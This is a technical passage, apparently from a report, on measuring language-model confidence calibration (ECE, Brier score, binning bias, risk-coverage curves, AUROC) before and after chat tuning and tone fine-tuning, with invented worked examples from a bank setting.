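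A fine-tune that makes replies more uniform could raise agreement between them without making any of them more accurate. In a related comparison of base and chat models, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*) had each model explain its answer five times and measured how much the wording overlapped. The chat model's explanations overlapped more in all three pairs of models and on all three benchmarks. The difference remained on the one benchmark where they repeated the test with the same answers and equal lengths. They measured the wording of explanations rather than the answers, but the result suggests that five replies from a chat model are less independent than five from its base model.

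Training aimed at one kind of confidence can also change another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a fine-tune meant to improve stated confidence. The fine-tune also cut the ECE of confidence measured by agreement across samples, from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those in training and from 30.5% to 18.2% on other questions.

### How the readings change between base and chat models

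Comparisons between base models and their chat versions give the clearest evidence that training changes all these measures. Turning a base model into a chat model involves far more training than changing its tone, so these comparisons show which measures can change but not how much a narrow fine-tune would change them.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and chat models on MMLU, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To separate the effect of training from that of format, they ran each base model with a plain prompt, its chat version with the same prompt, and the chat version with its chat template. In the last two rows of the table, the model judged an answer that appeared either as its own earlier reply or in the user's message. The figures are ECE averaged over the six pairs.

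| Model and format | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat model, no template | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Chat model, template, answer as its own | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model, template, answer as the user's | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE of letter probabilities by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The template added another 2.7 points to ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. Within each family, it rose more in the smaller model.

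These figures are not comparable with the ECE of a model's chosen answer, because the researchers scored all four options, counting each as a separate prediction that was either right or wrong. If a model gives the options 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 on every question, and they are right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time, the ECE of its top answer is 0.21. Over all four options, the gaps are 0.21, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.06, which average 0.105, so the same model appears twice as well calibrated.

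With P(True) and the stated scales, the model judged each option separately, so the four confidences did not have to add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Models gave their own answers extra confidence, averaging 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for the stated percentage and 26.8 for the verbal scale. The researchers call this ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been sure. The differences for GPT-5.2 were in the same direction, at 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

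They recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which lowered ECE for all three methods. Part of that improvement may come from how they calculated ECE. Three of the four options are always wrong, so lowering confidence in every option will reduce this kind of ECE. The researchers also saw no clear separation between the model's confidence in right and wrong options. However, ECE also fell when the model judged a single answer without seeing any options. The average reductions there were 6 to 18 points over three datasets, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the wrong options.

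The method may fail after fine-tuning for agreeableness, because it relies on the model judging the user's answers more harshly than its own. Training that rewards agreement with the user could shrink or reverse that difference. The evaluator can check by presenting the answer to every model both as the user's and as the model's own. A change in the difference between the two results would be evidence of the persona's effect.

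*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that controlled instruction tuning made models overconfident in languages with little available text, even though the tuning data didn't include those languages and the models didn't perform any better in them.

### When answer probability and stated confidence disagree

Proskurina and colleagues scored only the answer the model chose, which is closer to what a user sees. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and a test of common sense. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then showed it to the model in a second prompt and asked for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. All the replies contained a usable number. Each cell in the table gives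 the base model's figure, then the chat model's, in per cent.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE of answer probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
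| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |

On ARC-Easy, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points from the base model to the chat model, while accuracy stayed the same. This made its stated confidence much better calibrated, because the base model had been badly underconfident, with stated confidence of 49.2% and accuracy of 82.2%, and the chat model was only eight points overconfident. On MMLU, almost the same rise took stated confidence from 16 points below accuracy to 23 points above it. The same shift can therefore improve calibration on easy questions and worsen it on hard ones.

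The ECE of answer probability got worse in all nine combinations of model and test, but the ECE of stated confidence improved in six and got worse in three. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the difference. It found that models represent accuracy and stated confidence in nearly unrelated directions of their internal activity.

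These results are compatible with the increase in stated ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because the two studies asked about different answers. A chat model that gives 90% confidence to every answer does fairly well when it rates only its own answers and is usually right, but very badly when it must also rate three wrong options. Differences in models and prompts probably also contribute to the difference in results.

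Anyone judging a narrow fine-tune therefore has to measure both kinds of confidence at every checkpoint. *Confident in a Confidence Score* shows that the most informative score can change during training, so choosing one based on the original model is risky. If the bank's queue relies on answer probability and the evaluator has tested only stated confidence, a change like Qwen's on ARC-Easy would look like an improvement even though the scores that control the queue had become less reliable. If the bank shows customers a stated percentage and the evaluator has tested only answer probability, a change like Llama's on ARC-Easy would look like no change, even though the percentage customers see had risen from 49% to 90%.

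## Computing calibration error and testing selective answering

However the evaluator measures confidence, each model's results consist of a pair of numbers for every question. The first is a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the second is an outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three short formulas measure calibration from these pairs. None of them shows whether the bank's threshold still works, so the evaluator also has to test selective answering, in which the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold.

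### Confidence gap, ECE and Brier score

Over N questions, the confidence gap is:

gap = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)

The groups of answers used for ECE are called bins. If bin b holds n_b answers with mean confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

A right answer at 95% confidence adds only 0.0025 to the Brier sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025.

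ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap. Without absolute values, the ECE formula would give the gap itself, because the weighted bin averages add up to the overall averages. Taking absolute values stops overconfident bins from cancelling underconfident ones. ECE equals the size of the gap when every bin errs in the same direction. If half of a model's answers have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, the gap is zero but the ECE is 0.10. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that when the sum without absolute values is smaller in size than the ECE, the model is overconfident in some parts of the confidence scale and underconfident in others.

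### One thousand questions before and after a change of tone

The bank tests its chat model on 1,000 questions, fine-tunes it to sound more confident and tests it again. In this invented example, each model uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Original: answers | Original: right | Fine-tuned: answers | Fine-tuned: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
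| 0.75 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 700 | 570 (81.4%) |

Both models get 720 questions right, so accuracy is 72% for each. The original model is five points overconfident at every confidence level, so its ECE is 0.05. The fine-tuned model's ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.136 = 0.15. Because both models are overconfident at every level, their confidence gaps equal their ECEs, at 5 and 15 points. The Brier score rises from 0.1765 to 0.2025 after fine-tuning.

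The standard deviation of c − z across questions is √(Brier score − gap²), or about 0.42 for both models. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is 0.42/√1,000, or 1.3 points, so the 95% intervals are roughly 5 ± 2.6 and 15 ± 2.6 points. The ten-point rise is well outside sampling noise, even without the extra precision from pairing the models' results by question.

Splitting mean confidence by outcome is also useful. It rises from 81% to 90% on right answers and from 67% to 80% on wrong ones. The rise on wrong answers matters more to the bank, and an overall average can hide it in an accurate model. If a model gives 99% confidence to all 1,000 answers and 970 are right, its ECE is only 0.02, although it was almost certain of all 30 mistakes. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, found this pattern in language models fine-tuned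 to classify text. These models sometimes scored better on ECE and the Brier score than logistic regression, a simpler method known for good calibration, because their many right answers masked severe overconfidence on the errors. Fonseca and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each bin.

### Choosing bins

With three confidence levels, each level is its own bin. Token probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so the evaluator has to choose the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal steps, usually 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten equal-width bins. Equal-size bins each hold the same number of answers, so their boundaries depend on the data. Sahoo used eleven equal-size bins.

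Equal-width bins work poorly for chat models because most of the models' confidences are near the top of the scale. In the hypothetical fine-tune, 700 of the 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out and go undetected. Equal-size bins divide this range more finely, but Lane notes that a bin in a sparse part of the scale can cover a wide range of confidences.

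Equal-size bins also work poorly for stated percentages, because many answers can share the same value. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions in Dai and Wang's test. At that rate, 1,000 questions would give 684 such answers, which would spread over seven of ten bins of 100, and each answer's bin would depend on the order in which the software listed them. Answers with the same stated confidence should stay in one bin, even if the bins then differ in size.

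### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 72% confidence. It will seldom get exactly 72 of them right. It might get 68 or 77, and the ECE formula counts either result as calibration error. For a bin of n answers with accuracy p, the average size of this chance error is about:

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 100, the expected gap from sampling noise is 3.6 points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of about 0.036 on a test with 1,000 questions and ten such bins. With the same number of bins, the ECE would be 0.08 for 200 questions and 0.018 for 4,000.

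In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated results for a perfectly calibrated model a million times, using 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. The standard calculation systematically gave large calibration errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a model has a large real error, its bins are already off in one direction, so chance lowers the measured error about as often as it raises it.

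This makes a fine-tune look less harmful than it is. Take ten bins of 100 answers, with about 72% right in each bin, and suppose fine-tuning raises the true calibration error in every bin from zero to five points. The measured ECE would rise on average from about 0.036 to 0.056, only two of the five points. The confidence gap doesn't have this bias, because chance errors in different bins can cancel, so on average it would rise by the full five points.

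Roelofs and colleagues recommend two corrections. One subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. For squared ECE, Lane's formula for the amount to subtract from a bin's squared error is conf_b(1 − conf_b)/(n_b − 1). If a bin of 100 answers has 75% confidence and 70% accuracy, its squared error is 0.0025, and chance accounts for 0.0019 of that. The other correction, the monotonic sweep, chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-size bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In the simulations, the subtraction worked better for well-calibrated models and the sweep for badly calibrated ones. Equal-size bins were less biased than equal-width bins for every binning method.

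The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice of method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the classifiers, and the sweep did for seven. Even with these corrections, small errors take a lot of data to detect. Lane reports that at least 500 samples are needed to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 for an error of 2%.

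The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias. Resampling adds more chance error to every bin, so the resampled ECEs tend to lie above the original figure. Sahoo's intervals are consistent with this. The original model's ECE is 0.097, and its interval extends 0.029 above that figure and 0.022 below it. The intervals for the other two models also extend further above the estimate than below it. The evaluator should therefore use the same binning rule for every model and apply the paired bootstrap to a corrected ECE.

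A permutation test can also compare two models. It randomly swaps their results many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Sahoo used 5,000 shuffles to compare the agreeable model with the original and got p = 0.38, so a difference at least that large would be common if the two models were equally well calibrated.

Some evaluators also report the maximum calibration error, the largest error in any single bin. In Sahoo's experiment it rose from 0.199 in the original model to 0.223 in the agreeable one. This rise of 2.4 points is weak evidence of a change, because each of his eleven bins held about 91 answers, which gives a bin's accuracy a standard error of about five points.

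### When accuracy changes too

The Brier score reacts to mistakes as well as to miscalibration. Lane explains how to split it into three parts, where a is overall accuracy:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_b (n_b/N) × (conf_b − acc_b)²

resolution = Σ_b (n_b/N) × (acc_b − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability, despite its name, is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, and when accuracy is above 50%, uncertainty grows as accuracy falls. The split is exact when all the answers in each bin have the same confidence, as they do in the example.

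The table adds a second invented model, fine-tuned for warmth. This model gets only 65% of the questions right, but its confidence on right answers has the same distribution as the original model's, and so does its confidence on wrong answers.

| | Original | Confident tone | Warm, less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.1765 | 0.2025 | 0.2052 |
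| Reliability | 0.0025 | 0.0231 | 0.0126 |
| Resolution | 0.0276 | 0.0222 | 0.0349 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2016 | 0.2016 | 0.2275 |

The two fine-tuned models have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. The confident model is as accurate as the original but expresses too much confidence. The warm model makes 70 more mistakes than the original, and it expresses as much confidence in its mistakes as the original did in its own. Its ECE is also more than double the original's.

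Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove that this happens whenever two models are overconfident in every bin and share the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong answers. ECE then rises by the drop in accuracy times (1 − μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is the mean confidence on right answers and μ₀ is the mean on wrong answers. In the example, that is 0.07 × (1 − 0.81 + 0.67), or about 0.06.

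They also measured how much this matters in practice. For eight pairs of models on five sets of questions, they compared the difference in accuracy with the difference in ECE and found a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually also had the lower ECE. They then recalculated the comparisons at equal accuracy, in three ways:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
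- Keep all the questions, but reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of answers, which includes each model's own.

The calibration ranking often reversed, in up to 53% of the comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of those between a model's thinking and non-thinking modes, depending on the method and the kind of confidence. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, with the shared-outcome questions as a check.

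To lower the original model's accuracy to the warm model's, the evaluator weights each of the original's right answers by 0.65/0.72, or 0.90, and each wrong answer by 0.35/0.28, or 1.25. The original's ECE then becomes 0.11, the same as the warm model's, so the extra mistakes account for all of the apparent loss of calibration.

Equal-accuracy figures are useful only for finding out why calibration changed. The warm model's customers still get answers that are 11 points overconfident, and a well-calibrated model that lost accuracy would have lowered its confidence to match. Reweighting can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that gives every answer 72% confidence and is right 72% of the time has an ECE of zero, but reweighting its answers to 65% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.07. Evaluators therefore need to report the raw figures alongside the adjusted ones.

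The correction will probably change few conclusions about tone. Yang and colleagues found much lower reversal rates when the two models' accuracies differed by less than ten points, and the gap between a fine-tuned model and its neutral control will usually be smaller than that. The correction matters more for personas, because Ibrahim and colleagues found a seven-point rise in errors on open-ended questions.

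An increase in accuracy can hide damage to calibration in the same way. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning raised accuracy, which would normally lower the Brier score. The score instead rose by 0.065, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

### Selective answering at a fixed threshold and at equal coverage

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces selective answering to Chow's 1970 work. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering usually raises both.

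Suppose the bank sends an answer to the customer if the model's confidence is at least 0.9, and to a member of staff otherwise. With the original model, customers receive 400 answers, of which 40 are wrong. With the confident model and the same threshold, they receive 700, of which 130 are wrong. Selective risk rises from 10% to 18.6%, but the staff's queue shrinks from 600 answers to 300, so a manager who looked only at the queue would think the fine-tune had saved work.

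*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a measure for this situation. The evaluator sets a threshold to reach a target error rate, records the actual error rate on the test questions, and averages the absolute difference between the two over a range of targets. If the bank had chosen a threshold of 0.9 to keep errors at 10%, reusing it after the fine-tune would miss the target by 8.6 percentage points.

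A fixed threshold shows what happens if nobody adjusts the system. Comparing the models at equal coverage shows whether an adjustment could help. If the threshold drops to 0.7, the original model answers 70% of the questions and gets 210 + 360 = 570 of those 700 right. The confident model also gets 570 of its 700 most confident answers right, so both models are 81.4% accurate at 70% coverage. Discrimination is intact at that coverage and only the confidence scale has moved, so temperature scaling or a similar rescaling may be enough to correct the shift.

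A third invented model gives 100, 200 and 700 answers at the same three confidences as the confident model, but is 72% right at every level. Its confidence gap is also 15 points, and its ECE is 0.184. Recalibrating every answer to 72% confidence would reduce the ECE to zero. But the bank would gain nothing, because the error rate is 28% at any threshold, and staff who check the least confident answers catch no more errors than they would by checking at random. Other ways of rescaling the confidences wouldn't help either. According to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), a strictly increasing change of scale can alter calibration but doesn't change the selective risk at each coverage.

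The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The table shows four points on each model's curve. Where the cut-off falls among answers with the same confidence, the table's values are calculated as if the choice between them were random.

| Coverage | Original | Confident tone | 72% right at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.0% | 18.6% | 28.0% |
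| 70% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 28.0% |
| 90% | 25.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% |
| 100% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

At 40% coverage the confident model is much worse than the original, because its best 400 answers now have the same 0.95 confidence as 300 weaker ones. If the model wrote "95%" for each of those answers, no threshold can restore the bank's old 10% error rate. If the 0.95 is an average over token probabilities between 0.9 and 1, a higher threshold such as 0.97 might still separate the stronger answers. The evaluator should therefore draw the curve from the raw scores, not from bin averages.

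### Summarising the curve

One common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the calculation for a test of N questions with no tied confidences. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, computes the error rate R_i among the top i answers, and averages:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_i R_i

If four answers, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates as each answer is added are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the AURC is their mean, 0.33. A lower AURC is better. An error near the top of the ranking raises the AURC far more than one near the bottom, because it is included in the error rate at almost every coverage. With 1,000 questions, an error in first place adds about 0.0075 to the AURC, and an error in last place adds 0.000001.

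The AURC also rises when a model makes more mistakes, however well it ranks its answers. Some evaluators therefore subtract the area for an ideal ranking that puts every right answer first. In the four-answer example that area is 0.21, which leaves an excess of 0.125. The prediction-rejection ratio also compares the model's ranking with an ideal one. Accuracy still affects the excess area, though less than it affects the AURC, and the malware study uses the excess area together with performance at full coverage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also reports a generalised AURC, which counts accepted wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of accepted ones. At the bank's threshold of 0.9, that share rises from 4% to 13%.

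Papers differ on whether a larger area under the curve is better. It is in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), which plots accuracy instead of risk. The paper also reports selective gain, the accuracy at a given coverage minus the accuracy on all questions. At 40% coverage, the gain is 18 points for the original model and 9.4 for the confident model.

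### AUROC

The most common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong answers, and 0.5 means chance. The original model has 720 right answers and 280 wrong ones, which make 201,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 117,900 of these, and 55,800 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (117,900 + 27,900)/201,600 = 0.72. The confident model scores 0.67, mostly because the number of ties rises to 86,400. The model that is 72% right at every level scores 0.5. The warm model also scores 0.72, because the AUROC depends only on how the confidences of right and wrong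 answers compare, not on how many answers are right.

A single AUROC can't show where on the scale a change happened. The fall from 0.72 to 0.67 combines a large loss at 40% coverage, no change at 70% and a slight improvement at 90%. A bank that uses only one coverage level should give more weight to the curve at that level.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE. Xie, Liu and Yao tested five open chat models on seven tasks, computing ECE with ten equal-size bins. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 4B had similar AUROCs (0.83 and 0.81) but very different ECEs (0.016 and 0.182). An evaluator who saw only the AUROCs would expect the same threshold to work for both models, but Qwen3's confidences were far less accurate as probabilities. On a set of trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B had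 an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.41.

### Which results point to which damage

The table lists patterns an evaluator might find when comparing a fine-tuned model with its neutral control. A single model can show more than one.

| Accuracy | Confidence gap and ECE | Discrimination | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Both higher | Same AUROC, same risk at every coverage | The scale has moved. The old threshold lets more errors through, and a new one restores the old result. |
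| Same | Both higher | Same risk at some coverages, higher risk among the most confident answers, many ties | The scale has moved and confidences have bunched near the top. A new threshold helps only at some coverages. |
| Same | Any change, even an improvement | Lower AUROC, higher risk at most coverages | Confidence says less about which answers are right. Recalibration can lower ECE, but no threshold recovers the loss. |
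| Lower | Both higher, but equal after reweighting to the same accuracy | Same AUROC | The model makes more mistakes, and its confidence hasn't fallen to match. |
| Same | Same gap, higher ECE | Same AUROC | The model has become overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. |
| Same | The paired interval for the change includes zero | The paired interval for the change includes zero | The test detects no damage, though it may be too small to detect a modest change. |

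## Fine-tuning for a confident tone

Fine-tuning a chat model to replace hedged replies with assertive ones visibly changes its wording, but may or may not change its stated confidence and answer probabilities. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from how training treats each token, studies of how models represent their confidence, and experiments with reinforcement learning.

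### How training changes the wording

SFT applies the same loss as pretraining, the negative log probability of each token (cross-entropy), to the example replies. Its slope with respect to the logit of token i is:

∂L/∂z_i = p(i) − y(i)

Here y(i) is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Training moves the logits against this slope, so the example token's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

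Suppose the original model opens its reply about the capital of Australia with "I" (as in "I believe") 60% of the time, "It" 30% of the time and another word 10% of the time. The fine-tuning example is "It's Canberra, without question." The loss on "It" is 1.20, and a gradient step of size one adds 0.7 to the logit of "It" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit of "I". The probability of "It" rises from 0.30 to 0.59, and that of "I" falls from 0.60 to 0.32. Real training adjusts the weights instead of the logits, so the numbers would differ, but the probabilities would shift in the same direction.

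If the example had been "It's Sydney, without question", the step at the first token would have been identical. The slope depends only on the model's probabilities and the token in the example, not on whether the answer is correct. Removing wrong replies from the dataset doesn't fix this. Assertive wording would then appear only with right answers, but the dataset would contain no cases in which a hedge was the better choice.

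The hedges that fine-tuning removed may have been useful. Suppose the bank's original model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of hedging by 3 on every question. The model now hedges on 7% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. Of the 280 wrong answers in the bank's test, about 19 now include a hedge, down from 168. A hedge is still more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one, but customers will rarely see one.

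The loss also applies to the word "Canberra", and its effect there depends on where the replies came from. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 after "It's". If the developer sampled the replies from the model itself at a temperature of 1, Canberra appears in about 70% of them. Each of those replies pushes its logit up by 0.3 and each of the others pushes it down by 0.7, so the average push is zero. If the developer always took the model's most probable answer, Canberra appears in every reply and every push is upwards. The same happens on questions where the most probable answer is wrong, so this dataset trains the model to be more confident in the answers it already favoured. Replies from people or a stronger model push towards their own answers, which may be better than the model's. This reasoning doesn't show whether the effect spreads to questions outside the training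 data.

### Three possible outcomes and how to test for them

In the mildest case, fine-tuning changes only the wording, and the tone model's stated percentages and letter probabilities match those of the neutral control. The evaluator also needs a measure of the wording to confirm that the training worked, such as the share of replies that contain a hedge or another model's rating of how decisive each reply sounds. The bank's review queue would work as before, but customers who rely on the wording would check fewer wrong answers.

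Fine-tuning may instead raise stated confidence while the letter probabilities stay the same. To test this, the evaluator asks both models for a percentage in a separate request after each answer, and compares the results separately for right and wrong answers. The evaluator should also record the probabilities of the confidence digits, in case the written number is already near its ceiling, and give both models the same fixed answers to rate, half of them wrong. If the tone model rates all of these more highly than the control does, a change in the answers can't be the cause.

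Fine-tuning may also sharpen the answer probabilities. To test this, the evaluator starts each reply with "Answer:" and subtracts the second-highest letter logit from the highest. If the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the difference is 2, and if fine-tuning multiplies them by 1.5, it becomes 3. The evaluator then plots the tone model's difference on each question against the control's. The slope of the line is about 1 if nothing has changed and above 1 if the probabilities have sharpened.

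Free-text answers need more care, because fine-tuning for tone makes the model's stock phrases more probable. Suppose the original model gives the four words of "It's Canberra, without question" probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, which have a geometric mean of 0.37. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the geometric mean is 0.87. The model looks far more confident, but the probability of "Canberra" is still 0.7. Evaluators should therefore score only the tokens that state the answer.

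### How models represent accuracy and stated confidence

Fine-tuning can change stated confidence alone only if a model can express more confidence without becoming surer of its answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked for signals of both stated confidence and sureness in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with questions on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

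The researchers used one prompt that asked the model only to answer the question, and another that asked only how likely it was to answer correctly, without trying to answer. For each prompt, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The first probe predicted how often the model got the question right over 50 attempts, and the second predicted its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on questions outside the fitting data. The activations therefore held a fair estimate of the model's accuracy even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

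A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. If the model does represent its stated confidence separately from its estimate of its own accuracy, fine-tuning could move it along the direction for stated confidence and barely affect that estimate.

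The researchers also changed stated confidence directly. They subtracted the average activations behind low confidence from those behind high confidence, and added a multiple of the difference while the model stated its confidence. On MMLU, this raised the average confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.5% to 88.3%, while subtracting the difference lowered it to 18.9%. A difference computed from mathematics questions alone also worked on the other three sets of questions, and one computed from the base model worked on the chat version. The chat version's average confidence started at 87.8%, so it had little room to rise. It reached 95.8% at the strongest setting, though it could be lowered to 11.4%.

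These results suggest that a tone fine-tune could raise stated confidence on subjects absent from its training data, because a single adjustment worked across subjects. They also suggest that the estimate of accuracy might remain after the fine-tune. When Miao and Ungar used the first probe to choose a separate adjustment for each mathematics question, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama and from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral.

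Two probes can be at right angles and still give related readings. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the probes' cosine similarity is zero but their predictions match perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that linear probes aren't unique, and they compared sets of ten directions for each signal. These sets were about as far apart as random sets, which strengthens their case, but angles alone can't rule out related readings.

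In the same paper, the researchers found a stronger connection when they defined each direction by subtracting average activations. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence, and fell to −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. In the combined setting, larger shifts in stated confidence reduced accuracy more. Fine-tuning for tone affects the model while it is answering, so the combined setting may be the closer match to it.

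The experiments also cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and don't include fine-tuning for tone. They show that an intervention designed to separate the two signals can do so, but not whether fine-tuning on a few thousand assertive replies would have the same effect.

### How much stated confidence depends on the answer

Training on style could plausibly change a model's stated confidence if that confidence barely depended on the model's answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this dependence in *ADVICE*, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled up to 30 different answers from the model for each trivia question, and used the given options for multiple-choice questions. They then put each answer in the prompt and recorded the probability of every possible confidence rating.

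The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured how much the ratings differed between two answers to the same question. It is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and can't exceed about 0.69. Most pairs were close to 0, so replacing the answer hardly changed the confidence. When the answer was overwritten with meaningless filler tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models with results shown for this test, still favoured high ratings.

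Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the same weakness with a model that gives 90% confidence both to the claim that a person was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that an uncertain model tends to accept a claim just because it appears in the prompt.

The similarity in the ADVICE experiment has other possible explanations, though. The researchers paired answers that differed, whether or not one was right, and two wrong answers may deserve the same low rating. A model that gives almost everything the top rating will also show little difference between answers, whatever it has computed about them. Kim and Kang's comparison of correct answers with plausible wrong ones avoids the first problem. Models rated the correct answers only 5.6 points higher, which also suggests that their confidence depends only weakly on the answer.

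*ADVICE* also shows that, before any further training, these models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Across three models and three question sets, the AUROC was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.56. Such models have little discrimination to lose when they are fine-tuned for tone, but the fine-tuning can still raise their stated confidence. That matters to a customer who reads "95%" and decides not to check.

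*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used linear probes on a model's activations before and after it answered. The probes explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence at the last token before the answer and about 75% just after the answer. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question after writing it. This conflicts with the strongest reading of *ADVICE*, in which the answer hardly matters, but the two papers agree that stated confidence doesn't simply reflect the probabilities that produced the answer.

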